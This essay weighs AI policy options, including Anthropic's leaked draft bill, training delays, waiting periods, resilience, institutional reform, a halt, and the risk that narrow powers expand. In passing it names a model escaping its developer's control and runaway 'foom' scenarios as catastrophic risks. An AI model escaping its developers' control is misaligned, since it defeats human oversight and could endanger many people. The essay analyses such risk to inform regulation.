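On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

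To block the model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or to the independent evaluators who had tested the model. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, the court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft bill didn't tell the court to consider the harm from not blocking it.

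Suppose blocking a model would cost $5 billion in lost business and other benefits, and prevent a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. Blocking it is worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.5%. If a judge took "imminent" to mean more likely than not, the government would need a probability a hundred times higher, and a model with a 5% chance of killing a million people could stay on the market.

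Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the threshold came from California law. It does, but California uses it to decide which risks companies must assess and disclose. A mistake there means some paperwork for a company, whereas a court that wrongly refuses to block a model could allow a catastrophe. Cimino also argued that the power to halt a model needs protection against abuse, though he agreed that the bar for using it can't be so high that nobody ever does.

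Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thought the government should be able to take a model down first and argue about it in court later. The argument for acting first is that a company can recover from a few weeks of lost sales, but the worst AI accidents may be irreversible. This argument is weaker for less serious dangers, where an official could use repeated short suspensions to punish a company.

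Critics also objected that evaluators could certify themselves and take payment from the companies they tested, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding audits at the lowest price. Hashim compared the draft unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from July that would set standards for evaluators, but he thought Anthropic's provisions on security and automated AI research were better.

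The draft would also have overridden state laws like SB 53, and the Commerce Department would have had no power to raise standards later. For people who think the danger is great, such terms can make a narrow law worse than no law. In the running example, suppose Congress has an 80% chance of adopting the broad measure if it passes nothing now, and a 20% chance if it passes the narrow one. For someone who puts the risk at 10%, waiting is worth 560 and the narrow law 378. For someone who puts it at 1%, waiting is worth −16 and the narrow law 18.

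Anthropic promised to rewrite the part about state laws, which Cimino called "not precise enough". In November Amodei wrote that a federal law should mostly be a floor, leaving states free to go further in most areas. He also wanted existing liability to remain, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A narrow law that works as a floor is much less likely to crowd out a stronger one.

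### How much does a small step achieve?

Amodei also disclosed in his November essay that Anthropic was delaying the training of its next model, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The delay will last at least six weeks and affects *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Smaller-scale research will continue in the meantime.

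The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI progress to estimate how long the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. Its median estimate is two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the delay, although the group thinks this is slightly too low (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Most of the research that leads to dangerous capabilities continues during the delay.

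Restrictions on how companies use their new models could achieve more. Amodei proposed a waiting period, during which a company couldn't use a significantly more capable model to develop its next models. Anthropic is trying 14 days, and Amodei suggested that a law might start with 60 to 90.

| Waiting period | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work |
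|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

These are medians of very wide ranges, and they assume the rule lasts throughout the period of rapid progress. For the longer period, the group also generously assumed the rule would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement. Lifland and his colleagues favour a pause, so they aren't neutral, but they do think the waiting period would help.

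A delay's value depends on more than the number of days gained. Anthropic means to use the time to improve security and alignment, and a company that fixed a serious flaw in those six weeks could reduce the risk by much more than three days of delay would on their own. A company that learns how to slow down may also find it easier to do so again. But anyone who wants the delay mainly to allow more time for laws and safety research should expect very little from it.

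### Resilience

Some critics of narrow measures don't want stricter ones. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the robust choice is resilience, the general capacity to absorb and recover from harm. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and consider estimates of existential risk too unreliable to guide policy.

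They are particularly critical of attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands. If only a few companies have the technology, one security failure can be disastrous, and defenders elsewhere lack the tools to respond. They prefer stronger cyberdefences, protection for whistleblowers and independent researchers, incident reporting, and more technical expertise in government. Several of these would be useful even if their view of AI is wrong. SB 53 already includes two of them, whistleblower protection and incident reporting.

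The best argument for resilience is that a narrow measure works only against a disaster that somebody foresaw. Suppose there are ten separate dangers, each with a probability of 0.2% and a loss of 10,000. A narrow measure against any one of them costs 2 and prevents 30% of the loss, for an expected net benefit of 4. A resilience programme costs 10 and prevents 10% of the loss from all ten, for an expected net benefit of 10. The programme is better than the narrow measures combined if people can identify only two of the dangers in advance, but slightly worse if they can identify three.

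*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) applies similar reasoning to international rivalry. It recommends that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the AI race or slow it. This would avoid relying on one forecast of how AI will develop.

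Resilience can help a society rebuild after a cyberattack, but it is much less useful against a catastrophe that leaves nobody to recover. The choice between resilience and narrow measures therefore depends on how much of the danger comes from survivable disasters. Narayanan and Kapoor think most of it does. Someone who takes foom seriously would still want narrow measures against it, and the case for resilience doesn't rule out using both.

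### Better institutions

Some philosophers would take even broader measures. In his 2013 doctoral thesis and related essays, Nick Beckstead distinguished *targeted* attempts to improve the far future, which aim at a particular danger, from *broad* ones such as better education, government and international cooperation. He thought people concerned with the far future had probably paid too little attention to broad work.

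A broad measure can help in many ways at once, and its supporters don't have to predict which one will matter. Somebody in 1800 who wanted to protect the people of 2000 couldn't have designed a treaty on nuclear weapons, but they could have promoted science and accountable government, which would have left later generations better able to deal with dangers nobody had yet imagined.

Hilary Greaves's 2016 paper *Cluelessness* gives another reason to distrust targeted measures. She argued that an action's unforeseen effects over centuries may be far larger than the effects we can predict. Our cluelessness is troubling when we have serious reasons to expect both large benefits and large harms, and no good way to weigh those reasons. For example, an AI law might prevent a disaster, or it might give the lead to a less careful country. Better institutions could at least notice such mistakes and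 correct them.

But Greaves's problem of cluelessness applies to broad measures too, so it doesn't clearly favour them over targeted ones. A government that is better at cooperating can also cooperate on a dangerous project, and economic growth has funded both vaccines and nuclear weapons. Greaves has shown more interest in responding to cluelessness with work aimed directly at the long term, such as reducing the risk of extinction.

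The more practical difficulty is that broad improvements are slow. School reform, for example, takes decades to affect who runs a country. If advanced AI becomes dangerous within a few years, most broad improvements will come too late. They make much more sense against dangers that are far off or still unknown.

### The case for a halt

People who rate the risk very high complain that narrow measures do too little. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue that nobody knows how to make a superhumanly intelligent AI safe, and that only an international ban on building one would be enough. Lifland and his colleagues want the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate a slowdown with China. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, they would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could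 without losing its lead.

Suppose a halt would prevent 95% of the loss in the running example and cost 1,000. If the broad measure prevents 80%, the halt is better only if the probability of catastrophe is above 60%. But many supporters of a halt expect weaker measures to fail. If the broad measure prevents only 10% of the loss, the halt is better above 10.6%. The disagreement is therefore partly about how likely the catastrophe is and partly about whether testing, audits and waiting periods would stop it.

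The case for a halt is more reasonable than it looks if you consider only its downsides. A person can support a halt without thinking that doom is nearly certain. They could put the risk at 15% and believe that current safety methods will not work on much more capable systems. Governments can also end a halt if the danger turns out to be imaginary.

The same halt would lose 905 for someone who puts the risk at 1%, so it fails the unanimity test. Amodei opposes a halt because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, because the benefits of AI are great, and because he believes companies can build it safely. If one country stops and another doesn't, a halt could prevent far less than 95% of the loss. Lifland agrees that many years of slowdown would probably need China's cooperation, so his plan begins by seeking it.

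### What do experts prefer?

In a RAND study, *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 American experts in AI technology and policy to assess 11 kinds of legal and policy measures, including some of these options. They used the *Delphi method*, in which experts give their views over several rounds and can revise them after seeing how the group responded. The study had three rounds, held in January and February 2025.

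The experts weren't enthusiastic about most of the measures, and they grew more sceptical about feasibility as the rounds went on. They thought the most promising were incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards. The least promising were mandatory audits, mandatory standards and government restrictions on particular actors. They thought comprehensive federal action was unlikely within five to ten years.

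The study is weaker evidence for narrow measures than it seems, because the experts judged whether each measure was desirable and feasible. A measure can score badly because Congress won't pass it, even if it would work. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) asked experts whether 27 measures would reduce risks and were technically feasible. Independent audits before a model's release were among the top three.

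The RAND study was also small, included only Americans, and took place more than a year before the incidents of summer 2026. Illinois has since made independent audits mandatory, so at least one of the measures the experts rated lowest was feasible at the state level. That fits the experts' view that progress would probably come from outside the federal government.

### Do narrow powers stay narrow?

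A sceptic might accept a narrow measure but fear that it will grow into a broad one. In the running example, someone who puts the risk at 0.1% gains 1 from the narrow measure and loses 92 from the broad one, so they should vote against the narrow measure if it has more than about a 1% chance of growing into the broad one. Someone who puts the risk at 10% would welcome that growth, which gives the sceptic a reason to distrust promises that it won't happen.

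Such fears have some basis. Britain's Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act of 2000 let public bodies carry out covert surveillance, and ministers defended it largely as a tool against terrorism and serious crime. In 2008 the local council in Poole used it to follow a family for about three weeks to check whether they lived in the right area for a school. A tribunal later ruled this unlawful, and in 2012 Parliament required councils to get a magistrate's approval for such surveillance.

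American export controls, which are usually meant to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign adversaries, provide a recent case in AI. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used them to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and it allowed the models to return on 1 July. An executive order that month had called for voluntary government access to new models and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Yet an October analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, concluded that the government now had something close to a licensing system in practice.

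This shows that a government can use a power meant for foreign trade to control products at home. It isn't an example of a narrow AI law expanding, though, because Congress hadn't passed one. The government wanted to stop a model and used the power it had. Mowshowitz thinks the episode damaged relations with American allies, and that a formal power which companies could quickly challenge in court would have been much better. On this view, the government acted more broadly because it lacked a suitable narrow power.

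Amodei's list of four risks and the draft bill's court hearings are both ways to stop a power from growing, but a fixed list can omit a new danger and a hearing takes time. Frazier recommends *sunset clauses*, which end a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. These reassure sceptics, but they can end a measure that is still needed. A federal programme to protect chemical plants from terrorists lapsed in July 2023 because Congress failed to renew it, and inspectors lost their authority to enforce its security rules.
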